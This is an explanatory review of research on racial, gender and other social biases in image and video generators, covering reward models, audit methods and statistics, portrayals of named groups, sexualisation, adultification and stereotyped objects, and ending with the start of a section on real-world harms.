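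*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced bias through three stages of tuning a video model. People's choices in two preference datasets favoured white people and were not neutral on gender. Reward models trained on those choices had stronger biases of the same kind. The researchers then tuned the video model with different reward models and compared its output before and after, using prompts such as "A person is baking a batch of cookies". The gender balance shifted in whichever direction the reward model favoured, so tuning does not always produce more men. Tuning also made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame. The comparison was controlled, but an image model might respond differently.

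*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that reward models also favour attractive faces. CLIP, from which many of them derive, did not show this pattern, so the bias probably comes from the preference data. ImageReward was among the less affected models, perhaps because its instructions to raters put less weight on personal taste. Yet Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it was one of the two models with the strongest bias towards white faces in their test, so instructions that limit one bias may not reduce another. They also found that CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last, so not all of the racial skew can come from the raters.

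Choosing attractive training pictures doesn't necessarily increase gender stereotypes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained for longer than version 1.4 on pictures selected for their quality, but in Seshadri and colleagues' first comparison it amplified gender stereotypes by 12.07 points, slightly less than the 12.57 for version 1.4.

### Text and pictures made by other models

Some systems rewrite a user's prompt before passing it to the image generator. A rewriter that adds a profession, clothes or a setting can also add a stereotype. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compares the rewrites of prompts that name a culture with the rewrites of the same prompts without the culture. The comparison can show how much more detail the rewriter adds when a request departs from the default.

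Developers can also use a model to replace the captions in their training data. The new captions may describe a picture better than a shop's keywords do because they are longer and more consistent, but they can also repeat the habits of human writers. In the *American == White* study, Wolfe and Caliskan had a captioning model called BLIP describe studio portraits. It mentioned race or ethnicity for up to 36% of the Asian people and 18% of the Black people, but never for white people. If developers trained a generator on such captions, the plain word "person" would be paired mostly with white faces. Wolfe and Caliskan did not train one, so their experiment does not show how the captions would affect generated pictures.

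Finally, generated pictures can end up on the web and in the next dataset. Suppose 30% of the chefs in a dataset are women, but a model trained on it produces only 15%. If its pictures make up a fifth of the chefs in the next collection, women's share falls to

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% = 27%

If the model had reproduced the original 30%, the share would not have changed. This loop makes an imbalance worse only if an earlier step amplified it, or if people publish the stereotyped pictures more often than the others. Researchers could measure the effect with a controlled test, training the same model on datasets with different proportions of generated pictures. The experiments on text encoders, guidance and reward models did not vary this proportion, so they cannot show how large the effect is.

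## Who appears when the prompt names no gender or race

Anyone with access to a text-to-image model can count who appears in its pictures, even without knowing what causes any pattern they find. Researchers start with a prompt that names no gender or race, such as "a photo of a judge", and run it many times with different starting noise. A person or a classifier records the perceived gender, race or skin tone of the people shown, and the researchers compare the counts with a baseline.

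The method needs no access to the network or its training data, so it also works on commercial products. There it tests the whole product, including any change the company makes to the prompt before passing it to the model.

### How many pictures are enough

Even if a model showed women exactly half the time in the long run, a set of 100 pictures would rarely contain exactly 50 women. The usual 95% margin of error is

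margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of women and n is the number of pictures. For an even split and 100 pictures, this gives 1.96 × 0.05, or 9.8 percentage points. A count of 55 women is therefore compatible with an even split, and a count of 65 is not. With 20 pictures the margin is 22 points, and with 400 it is 4.9.

This margin covers only random sampling error. It doesn't include classifier mistakes, and it applies only to the exact wording of the prompt.

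### Workforce figures or equal shares

In Gupta and Brown's study, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 65 women in 100 pictures of nurses. That is 15 more than an equal split would give, but 22 fewer than would match the United States, where women make up 87% of registered nurses.

Comparing the pictures with workforce figures shows whether they misrepresent who does a job today, while comparing them with an equal split shows whether viewers see women and men in that job equally often. A model that matched the American workforce would make 96% of its mechanics men, which would be accurate but would repeat the stereotype in nearly every picture.

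Workforce figures also differ by country. *BAFIS* (2026), a study of prompts in English and German, found no increase in gender bias relative to German labour statistics, whereas earlier comparisons with American statistics had found one. Some of the models it tested still showed men in over 80% of pictures for one type of German prompt.

Matching a prompt to an official job category takes some guesswork too. American statistics list janitors (29% women) separately from maids and housekeepers (89% women). Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% for "cleaner", but a user who types that word probably means one of the two jobs.

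Other baselines include the training data, which researchers use to measure amplification, and the pictures people already see online. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) compared 16,000 generated pictures with 8,000 from Google Image Search. Search results can be skewed too, so a model that matches them isn't necessarily balanced, but it may be no worse than the search results it replaces. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) treats a bias report as a measurement of gaps and sets no ideal or pass mark.

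### Two audits from 2023

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 generate pictures of workers in 146 occupations. To avoid assigning a gender or ethnicity to people who don't exist, they also made 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that combined 17 options for ethnicity with four for gender, and used a program to sort these into 24 clusters by appearance. They then matched each picture of a worker to a cluster. Forty percent of the workers fell into the largest cluster, whose reference pictures came mostly from prompts for white men.

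Women make up 47% of American workers in the fifth of occupations closest to gender balance. For these occupations, the clusters associated with the word "woman" contained 32% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 6% from DALL·E 2. In the occupations with the most Black workers, Black people hold 22% of the jobs, while the clusters associated with them contained 17%, 16% and 5% of the pictures from the same three systems. These shares are approximate because some clusters mix several groups, but the systems ranked in the same order on gender when a captioning model described the pictures instead.

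Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) examined 5,100 pictures from Stable Diffusion, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three crime-related words. Reporters labelled gender by eye and counted almost three men for every woman. Women appeared in about 3% of the pictures of judges, although 34% of American judges are women.

For skin tone, Bloomberg averaged the colour of each face and assigned it to one of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. About 70% of the pictured fast-food workers had darker skin (types 4 to 6), while 70% of real American fast-food workers are white. Bloomberg acknowledges that these figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures colour and the other race. American labour statistics also record Hispanic origin separately from race, so their white category includes many Hispanic people. More than 80% of the pictured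 chief executives and lawyers had lighter skin, and this contrast between jobs in the same set of pictures is firmer evidence because it doesn't rely on government data.

### "A person" in two commercial generators

A prompt that names a job can also evoke stereotypes about that job. Balestri left out the job as well and asked two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". The two models each produced 400 pictures per prompt, for a combined total of 3,200. The table shows the percentage of pictures that DeepFace, the face-analysis program, classified as showing men.

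| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| an individual | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| a person | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| someone | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 70.6 | 6.3 |

Across both models, 61.5% of the people were women, but neither model's own share was close to that. GPT's average also depends on the choice of prompts. Without "someone", its share of men would rise from 71% to 85%. The four phrases mean nearly the same thing, but an audit that used only one could have concluded that GPT overwhelmingly favoured men or that it favoured women, depending on the phrase.

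The models differed much less on race. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white. It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black, compared with 38 people in GPT's, and nobody from either model as "Indian". Both shares of white people are higher than in the population of the United States or the world. The people were also young, with an average estimated age of 27 for Gemini and 32 for GPT.

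Balestri suggests that Gemini may prefer women because Google over-corrected for the male bias in its training data. The study can't test this because it examines only the two models' outputs. An effort to increase diversity would probably have changed the racial mix too, but the 96% white result suggests that the mix did not change, at least for these prompts.

### Measuring skin tone in a generated picture

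Warm light can make a pale face look tanned, so Balestri did not simply average the colour of the face, as Bloomberg had done. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program evens out the contrast and corrects the colour of the light. It assumes that the brightest part of the background is white and shifts the whole picture accordingly.
2. It locates the features of the face and keeps only skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
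3. It sorts the remaining pixels into four groups of similar colour and averages the largest groups, which reduces the effect of shadows and shiny patches.
4. It finds the closest reference colour on each of three scales, including Fitzpatrick and the ten-shade Monk scale.

The correction can fail if the brightest thing in the background is a yellow lamp or a painted wall. It also can't remove the effect of make-up. Balestri noted that the women often wore blush, which makes the measured skin darker and redder, and that this may partly explain why women had darker readings than men.

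On the Monk scale, where 10 is the darkest shade, GPT's averages for the four prompts ranged from 3.4 to 3.9 and Gemini's from 4.2 to 5.1. For "a person", 18% of Gemini's pictures fell into the Fitzpatrick types that Bloomberg counted as darker skin, compared with 0.2% of GPT's. Yet DeepFace labelled about 96% of Gemini's people white. Either many of those with darker skin were white people with tans or heavy make-up, or DeepFace labelled as white some people whom viewers would not. The 96% figure is therefore less certain for Gemini than for GPT, whose pictures showed light skin by both measures.

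### Twenty jobs in four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer models are fairer. They chose 20 jobs, half done mostly by men and half mostly by women, though a few were nearly balanced. For each job, each of four versions of Stable Diffusion made 20 pictures from each of five prompts, such as "a headshot of a librarian". That gives 100 pictures per job and model, and 8,000 in all.

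DeepFace classified 76.4% of the people as men. Even in the ten jobs done mostly by women, it classified 57.6% as men. The abstract says that the models underrepresent women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, compared with the American workforce. That range combines two sets of averages, which the table lists separately. The last column instead gives the average distance from an even split, in either direction.

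| Version | Men | Shortfall of women, all jobs | Shortfall, jobs done mostly by women | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 | 29.1 |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest version, was about 7 points better than the oldest, version 1.5, when measured against the real workforce, but no better when measured against an even split between men and women. It showed more women as teachers and social workers, which brought it closer to the real workforce. But 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions, and the figures imply that women appeared in only about 5% of its pictures of traditionally male jobs.

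The share of men also varied with the wording of the prompt. Gupta and Brown report that it varied more in newer versions, with the standard deviation across the five prompts rising from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3 Medium. However, each share comes from only 20 pictures, so chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 11 points. Chance variation is also greatest near an even split, where version 3 Medium has more of its results, so chance could explain part of the apparent rise.

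### How far to trust the labels

Gupta and Brown checked 50 of DeepFace's labels and confirmed 48, which is consistent with an error rate of about 1% to 13%. A random sample of 50 would also include only two or three social workers, too few to show whether DeepFace is reliable for a particular job.

Audits have produced conflicting results for some jobs. Gupta and Brown found that only 22% of the social workers in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures were women. Bloomberg's reporters, who looked at every picture themselves, found that women with darker skin made up the majority of Stable Diffusion's social workers. Gupta and Brown also found women in 8–20% of the pictures of cleaners, while Luccioni and colleagues found that captions for cleaners mentioned women more often than expected from workforce figures.

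Different prompts and model versions may explain these gaps. But classifiers are known to mistake darker-skinned women for men, which is why Bloomberg didn't use one. Social workers had the lowest share of white people of all 20 jobs in Gupta and Brown's pictures, so such errors could have inflated the count of men among them.

Gupta and Brown also switched off the setting that makes DeepFace reject a picture if it can't find a clear face. They report that DeepFace detected a face in every picture, but with the setting off, it gives an answer even for a blurred head or someone seen from behind. They generated everything at 512 × 512 pixels, although SDXL and 3 Medium are designed for pictures twice as wide and high, which may have made the faces from those two versions harder to classify.

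These problems are unlikely to overturn the result for programmers, who were men in at least 97% of pictures from every version. They do make the overall figure of 76.4% less exact than the large sample suggests, though Bloomberg's hand count of almost three men per woman is similar.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium dates from 2024 and is not a current leading model. Gupta and Brown made a small comparison with OpenAI's newer GPT-image-1, using 20 pictures for each of five jobs. Their figures for the separate jobs add up to 70 men in 100 pictures, compared with about 84% for Stable Diffusion. All 20 of GPT-image-1's construction workers were men. The comparison suggests some improvement, but the margin of error for a single job is about 20 points, too wide to conclude much about any one of them.

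### Jobs, surnames and places

Most audits use prompts that name jobs, because workforce figures are easy to find. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) added surnames and places, for which the US census also records race. These details serve as proxies for race in American discrimination law. A bank that refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods may be discriminating by race without mentioning it.

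They used 50 jobs, 50 surnames and 50 places, with prompts such as "A person from Baltimore", and generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of three models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each person as white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. To compare the result with the census, they used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions. In this invented example, both models have the same distance from the census:

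| | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | |
| Model A | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Model B | 45% | 20% | 35% | 0% | 0.25 |

For Model A, the differences of 25, 15, 5 and 5 points add up to 50, and half of that is 25 points, or 0.25. A quarter of the pictures would have to show someone of a different race to match the census. Readers can't tell from this number which groups are missing, since Model A shows too many white people while Model B shows too few.

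These are the average distances for the real models:

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Places | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Surnames | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Flux Schnell, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Google's Imagen 4 Fast were about equally far from the census, and both showed too many white people. Imagen produced only 172 people classified as Black in about 15,000 pictures, and it underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, largely because it showed too few white people and too many Asian people, for instance as chief executives and actors. Mucher and colleagues point out that its mix is closer to the world's population than to America's.

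Stable Diffusion also produced the widest range of skin tones and the darkest on average. It would therefore rank first among the models for skin-tone diversity but last for matching the census.

All three models roughly matched the census's racial breakdown for surnames tied to one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim. They did worse with names like Charles, which many Black Americans have, showing too few Black people. The pictures of Black people also resembled one another more than pictures of other groups did, which a count by race would not show.

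Mucher and colleagues checked a sample of 300 labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between two human reviewers and averaged 0.715 between the reviewers and Gemini, which is good agreement for race. The label "Hispanic" was much less reliable, because Gemini applied it to many people the reviewers considered white. The results for Black people are therefore more reliable than those for Hispanic people.

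The prompts used jobs, names and places in which one racial group is especially common, so the averages don't describe typical requests. They also specified a plain portrait in the style of an ID photo. The three models are cheaper, faster versions rather than their makers' best.

About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues ask whether a model should reproduce that share or show a more equal future. Their method leaves the decision to whoever uses the audit, such as a school choosing an image generator, rather than treating the census as a target.

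### The newest models

As of early December 2026, no published study on the scale of Balestri's appears to have counted who OpenAI's GPT Image 2 or Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro depict when prompted for "a person". The closest evidence comes from audits that used narrower prompts or different measures.

Dai and colleagues selected neutral prompts that tended to produce stereotyped pictures, then rated how stereotyped the pictures were on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, the highest of four models, and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. But Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions, so its score covers a different and possibly easier set of prompts.

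*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) covered 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. But most of its prompts named a gender and a race, and its main results are about how attractive the faces are.

*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports how often Midjourney shows men in response to neutral prompts. The researchers generated two pictures for each of 67 occupations, one from a prompt that named the job and one from a prompt that described the role. Men appeared in 73.9% of the 134 pictures, including 82.1% of those generated from job names and 65.7% of those generated from descriptions. One picture per prompt is enough to estimate the overall share to within about 7 points, but not to tell whether Midjourney usually shows a particular occupation, such as plumbers, as men.

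*EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven models, including FLUX.2-pro, Seedream 5 and Nano Banana 2, on emergency scenes. When the prompt named no group, both the person in danger and the nearest bystander were mostly men. The models differed greatly in overall bias. Nano Banana 2 scored 17.6, and the worst model, a version of Qwen-Image, scored 37.1.

The type of picture can also affect who appears. For *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), four researchers labelled pictures from GPT Image 2, GPT Image 1.5 and both newer Nano Banana models by hand, and found stereotypes more often in comics and storyboards than in photos. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) compared pictures of one software engineer with pictures of teams. In the team pictures, GPT Image 2 showed no significant bias toward men, Imagen 4 showed a weaker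 one than in its portraits, and both usually mixed skin tones. A model that can produce a varied team may still produce a man almost every time someone asks for one engineer, because each portrait shows only one person and the model makes each one separately.

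## How named groups are portrayed

Counting the people in the pictures is not very informative when the prompt names their group. A model asked for 50 pictures of an American man with his house and 50 of an African man with his house will show roughly equal numbers of each. Any stereotype will be in the houses, the clothes or the poses.

A company can make the people in generated images more diverse without removing stereotypes from how they are portrayed. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's DALL·E generated pictures of workers with a range of skin tones, which the researchers credit to OpenAI's safeguards. But the houses it generated beside "an African man" looked simpler and more worn than those beside "an American man".

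Researchers measure how groups are portrayed by describing the pictures, paying people to rate them, running a classifier for sexual content, or calculating how similar the pictures are. Raters and classifiers can be biased too, so it matters who or what made each judgment.

### Regional detail and stereotype

Bianchi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten descriptions. "An attractive person" produced faces with pale skin and blue eyes, "a thug" produced faces with dark skin, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. When they asked for a man of a given nationality with his car, the American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition.

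Pictures of objects without people also defaulted to one region. The researchers compared pictures of "a front door" with pictures of front doors in North America, Asia and Africa. By CLIP's measure, 99% of the pictures with no region specified were closest to the North American ones.

Pictures of Ethiopian and American streets should look different, and Ethiopia does have fewer new cars. Regional detail becomes a stereotype when the pictures vary much less than the place does, or when they all show its poorest part. Testing this properly would require a baseline such as a housing survey, which the study did not have. The researchers interpreted most of the pictures themselves and did not recruit Ethiopians or Iraqis to say which details looked accurate. They deliberately chose striking examples, arguing that these alert people to a risk better than rates do. The examples show that Stable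 Diffusion produced such pictures, but not how often.

### Prompts that contradict the stereotype

Results are easier to interpret when the prompt contradicts a stereotype, because the typical house in a region is irrelevant if the user has asked for a mansion. Bianchi and colleagues tried "a photo of an African man and his mansion" and still got a hut or a broken-down building. When they changed the man to "a wealthy African man", he appeared in a suit, but the house did not improve. Google Image Search found a photograph of an African man in front of an ornate house, so suitable images exist on the web.

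Other prompts failed in similar ways. Most pictures for "a white poor person" showed people with darker skin, some with blue eyes added. In DALL·E's pictures for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the woman appeared to be listening to someone else. The problem disappeared when the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde".

In 2023 the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev and his colleagues tried to reverse the familiar aid-campaign image of a white doctor with suffering Black children. They gave the image generator Midjourney prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), the children were almost always Black, and in 22 of more than 350 pictures the doctors were white. Midjourney could produce Black African doctors or suffering white children when asked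 for either alone. The only picture that combined the two as requested showed a traditional healer holding the hands of a shirtless white child in beads.

Some of this may come from a more general weakness of image models, which often attach a description to the wrong object. A prompt for a red cup on a blue table, for example, can give a blue cup. If Midjourney applied "Black African" to everyone in the image instead of just the doctors, it would show Black doctors with Black children, which is mostly what it produced. A control prompt for white doctors with Black children would help to distinguish this weakness from stereotyping, because a model that only mixes up descriptions should fail on it about as often. Alenichev told reporters that the work wasn't meant as a rigorous study.

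Other pictures from the experiment are harder to defend. For "HIV patient receiving care", 148 of 150 patients were Black. About two-thirds of people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so a realistic set would include many Black patients, but probably fewer than 99%. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) reproduces Midjourney's picture for "doctors help children in Africa", which shows an elephant as the doctor.

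A model may be able to produce pictures that it doesn't produce from a text prompt alone. Michigan Public reports that the Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for an "elegant African man on the runway" and got ragged, poor-looking people. He then supplied about 40 reference pictures, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, and Midjourney produced the older African models in rich fabrics that he wanted.

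### Whether newer models still fail

Newer models still fail on some prompts of this kind, but nobody appears to have repeated the doctor experiment on the latest ones and published the counts. Sadki (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, describes a February 2026 panel where Alenichev presented further tests with Midjourney. A complex prompt finally produced Black doctors helping white children, but over successive iterations the doctors became white and the children Black. Sadki doesn't give the Midjourney version or the number of attempts. Dai and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence that a recent model can override an explicit instruction, reporting that Qwen-Image failed to show a woman mover on request.

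*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* used prompts that describe a situation involving two people, "one" and "the other", without specifying who is who. With English prompts, 18% of GPT Image 2's photos were stereotyped and 68% were neutral, while 40% of its comics were stereotyped and 16% were neutral. Nano Banana 2's stereotyped share was 17% for photos and 45% for comics.

Much of the increase could be because a comic has to show who did what, while a photo can leave it open. Another 43% of GPT Image 2's comics were neither stereotyped nor neutral. If most of those reversed the stereotype, the comic format led the model to assign roles more often without making it favour the stereotyped version.

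### Sexualised portrayals of women

In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) were studying nationality in Stable Diffusion 2.1 when they came across sexualised pictures by accident. They generated 50 pictures for each prompt, such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru". For women from several countries, the program's safety filter blocked 7 to 10 of the 50 pictures and returned black squares instead.

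They then ran an automatic detector on the pictures. It scores each one for several categories, including "sexy", which means sexually explicit but not pornographic, and "neutral". These are average scores for some of the countries:

| Woman from | "Sexy" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
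| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The abstract says that the model sexualised Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women more than women of other nationalities. The scores strongly support this for the Latin American countries and Mexico, the only places in the table where "sexy" exceeds "neutral". India scored only slightly above the United States, and Egypt scored below it. Ethiopian and Japanese women scored lower than British women, so the pattern doesn't extend to all women of colour.

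The exact values are doubtful. Ghosh and Caliskan describe them as probabilities, but Colombia's two scores add up to 1.24, which is impossible if the categories exclude one another. Detectors can also be biased against particular groups, so they looked at the pictures as well. American and European women mostly appeared in headshots, while the pictures of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips. They give no count for this comparison. Neither a prompt for a front-facing photo nor regional accuracy can explain the difference. A more likely source is training text like LAION-400M's captions, where "Latina" often appeared with sexual terms.

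### Black girls who look older

Psychologists use the term "adultification" for adults' tendency to see Black girls as older and less innocent than white girls of the same age. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether image models show a similar bias. They requested 360 pictures from each of four models. Each request was for a Black or white girl in a dress, gave her age as 10, 14 or 18, and included one of three adjectives about attractiveness.

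The researchers found automatic raters unreliable, so they recruited 192 people in the United States, balanced by gender and broad racial group. For each picture, six people estimated the girl's age and scored how revealing her clothes were from 1 to 5. The table gives the average estimated age of the Black girls minus that of the white girls, in years. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

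| Age in prompt | Meta's generator | Playground v2.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2† | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2† | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2† | +3.5† | +2.5† | −0.5 |

Playground also showed Black girls in more revealing clothes at every age, by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Meta's generator had a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 points, which was significant only at age 10. The other two models had no significant clothing gap. Two of the four models therefore fit the abstract's general statement that image models depict Black girls as older and in more revealing clothing. The largest age gaps are for 18-year-olds, who are legally adults.

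The raters could have contributed to the age gaps, since people who adultify real girls may do the same with generated ones. But the raters judged Stable Diffusion's Black 10-year-olds younger than its white ones, so a general habit of overestimating Black girls' ages can't account for all the results. Castleman and Korolova's picture test didn't include Asian or Latina girls, so it can't show whether the effect is specific to Black girls.

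### Faces that look alike

A model can also stereotype a group by giving everyone in it nearly the same face. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) measured this in SDXL in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of six racial groups, turned each face into a list of numbers, and calculated each face's average cosine similarity to the others in its group.

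If the pairs in a group of three pictures have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the pictures' average similarities to the other two are 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55. The group's mean is the average of these, 0.6. A higher mean indicates less variety.

Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with a mean similarity of 0.61, and white faces were the most varied. The scores came from the researchers' own race classifier, which was trained to group faces by race, so it may make some groups look more uniform than a person would find them. But when AlDahoul and colleagues retrained SDXL on a varied set of photographs, the Middle Eastern mean fell to 0.41 on the same measure, so the classifier alone does not explain the original score. Similarity scores for real photographs of each group would be a useful baseline.

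The abstract also says that SDXL shows nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. The researchers based this description on inspecting a sample they call "very small". The stereotype comes from showing nearly all of the men this way. A single such picture can be accurate, since many Middle Eastern men do have beards and some wear traditional dress.

Ghosh and Caliskan found a similar difference between nationalities. Generated pictures of people from the United States, Britain and Germany varied more than those of people from Egypt, Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea. This is weaker evidence that the models represent some countries more narrowly than others, because they measured variation with CLIP, which has its own gaps in what it learned about those countries.

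### "A car for women"

Stereotypes can affect a picture with no people in it. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, first posted in August 2025, Choi, Lee and colleagues used five models to generate pictures of eight kinds of object, including cars, laptops, sofas and teddy bears. For each object, one prompt named only the object and nine others added a group, as in "car for women" or "car for elderly". Every prompt asked for one product and no people. Each model generated 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000.

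GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can analyse pictures, recorded eight attributes of each picture. Four of these, including colour and whether the object had text on it, were used for every type of object. GPT-4o chose the other four based on sample pictures, and for cars they included body type and wheel design. A team member who had not worked on the extraction checked 1,040 of the recorded values and agreed with 92.3% of them.

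The study's divergence score compares how often each value appears under the plain prompt and under a group's prompt:

divergence = ½ × Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q / m)

Here p is a value's share under the plain prompt, q is its share under the group's prompt, m is the average of the two, and Σ means adding up over all the values. The score is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the prompts have no values in common. Suppose half the plain cars are black and half are white, while all the cars "for women" are white. The average is 25% black and 75% white, and the two halves of the formula are about 0.10 and 0.21, which add up to a divergence of 0.31. The researchers average the score over all eight attributes.

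Across all models and objects, the objects generated "for" elderly people (0.302), women (0.295) and Latinx people (0.291) differed most, on average, from those generated with no group in the prompt. Objects for white people (0.234) and middle-aged people (0.222) differed least. The closest group varied by model, and for Qwen-Image and SDXL it was men.

These gaps between groups are fairly small, and every score is partly due to chance, because even two batches of 20 pictures from the same prompt would differ. To account for this, Choi and colleagues measured how large a difference they would get by shuffling the pictures at random. About 75% of their 360 comparisons between a group and the plain prompt were significant at the 1% level.

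A difference between pictures of "a car" and "a car for women" isn't necessarily a stereotype, since the user asked for something aimed at women and real preferences may differ. The researchers accept this but object to exaggeration, especially when all 20 pictures are the same. Flux 2 Pro made every laptop "for women" rose gold, and GPT Image 1 made every teddy bear "for Black people" chocolate brown. Two models produced pictures of menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women".

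According to the abstract, 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and group gave 20 pictures with the same attribute value. That percentage comes from 852 cases out of about 3,200, a total that is right only if each of the eight attributes counts separately. One attribute is whether the background contains text. Plain product photos usually have none, so many of the uniform cases may have nothing to do with stereotypes.

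Low uniformity can also be misleading. SDXL's objects seemed varied partly because 56.4% of its pictures included people or several products, contrary to the instructions. The researchers also repeated the test on Nano Banana 2, a much newer model. They again found rose gold laptops for women, and in 16 cases an attribute never varied.

### Generated video

Early evidence on video mostly matched the findings on jobs. According to *FAIRT2V*'s summary, *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's video generator Sora consistently associated particular occupations with one gender, even though the prompts were neutral.

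In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) looked at more than jobs. They generated 3,660 five-second videos in sets of 30. Some showed the face of a person from a named group against a grey background, and others were generated from standard lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The researchers used CLIP to convert 20 frames from each video into lists of numbers, which they then averaged.

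The researchers used a score much like the one Girrbach and colleagues used for CLIP. They calculated how much closer each group's videos were to the pleasant videos than to the unpleasant ones, then divided the difference between the groups by the standard deviation. The result is an effect size, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large.

White Americans were more strongly associated with pleasantness than Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.13. The effect size was 1.41 between white and Black men, but there was no significant difference between white and Black women. Women were more strongly associated with pleasantness than men, with an effect size of 1.07.

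Some of the racial gap could come from CLIP, given how often it labelled Black men as criminals in Birhane and colleagues' test. The researchers compared their method with people's ratings of ten categories of picture and found a correlation of 0.91. They also had people check the results for jobs and awards, and human judgment matched the direction of each significant bias. Neither check tests whether CLIP treats Black and white faces alike when it measures pleasantness. Running the same test on real videos of both groups would help separate Sora's bias from CLIP's.

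The results for jobs are therefore more reliable. Across 17 occupations, Sora tended to associate a job more strongly with men when men made up a larger share of its workforce, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation for white people was 0.83. Sora ranked the jobs in much the same order as the labour statistics, but these correlations don't measure whether it exaggerated the differences.

Sun and colleagues deliberately used plain backgrounds and little movement, which made the faces easier to compare. Their videos can't show whether Sora stereotypes what people do, such as who gives orders in a meeting and who takes notes.

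## How the stereotypes reach and harm people

Most studies so far have measured the models rather than their effects on people. A stereotype in the data or the model can reach people in three ways. Software built on the model can label, rank or select them. People who see the model's pictures can come to believe the stereotypes in them. The stereotype can also affect the real people in the training photographs, whose permission the dataset makers usually did not ask for.

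### "Gorillas" in Google Photos

Google released its Photos app, which sorted users' pictures under labels such as "skyscrapers", in May 2015. A couple of months later the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Comparing Black people to apes is a centuries-old racist insult. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label.

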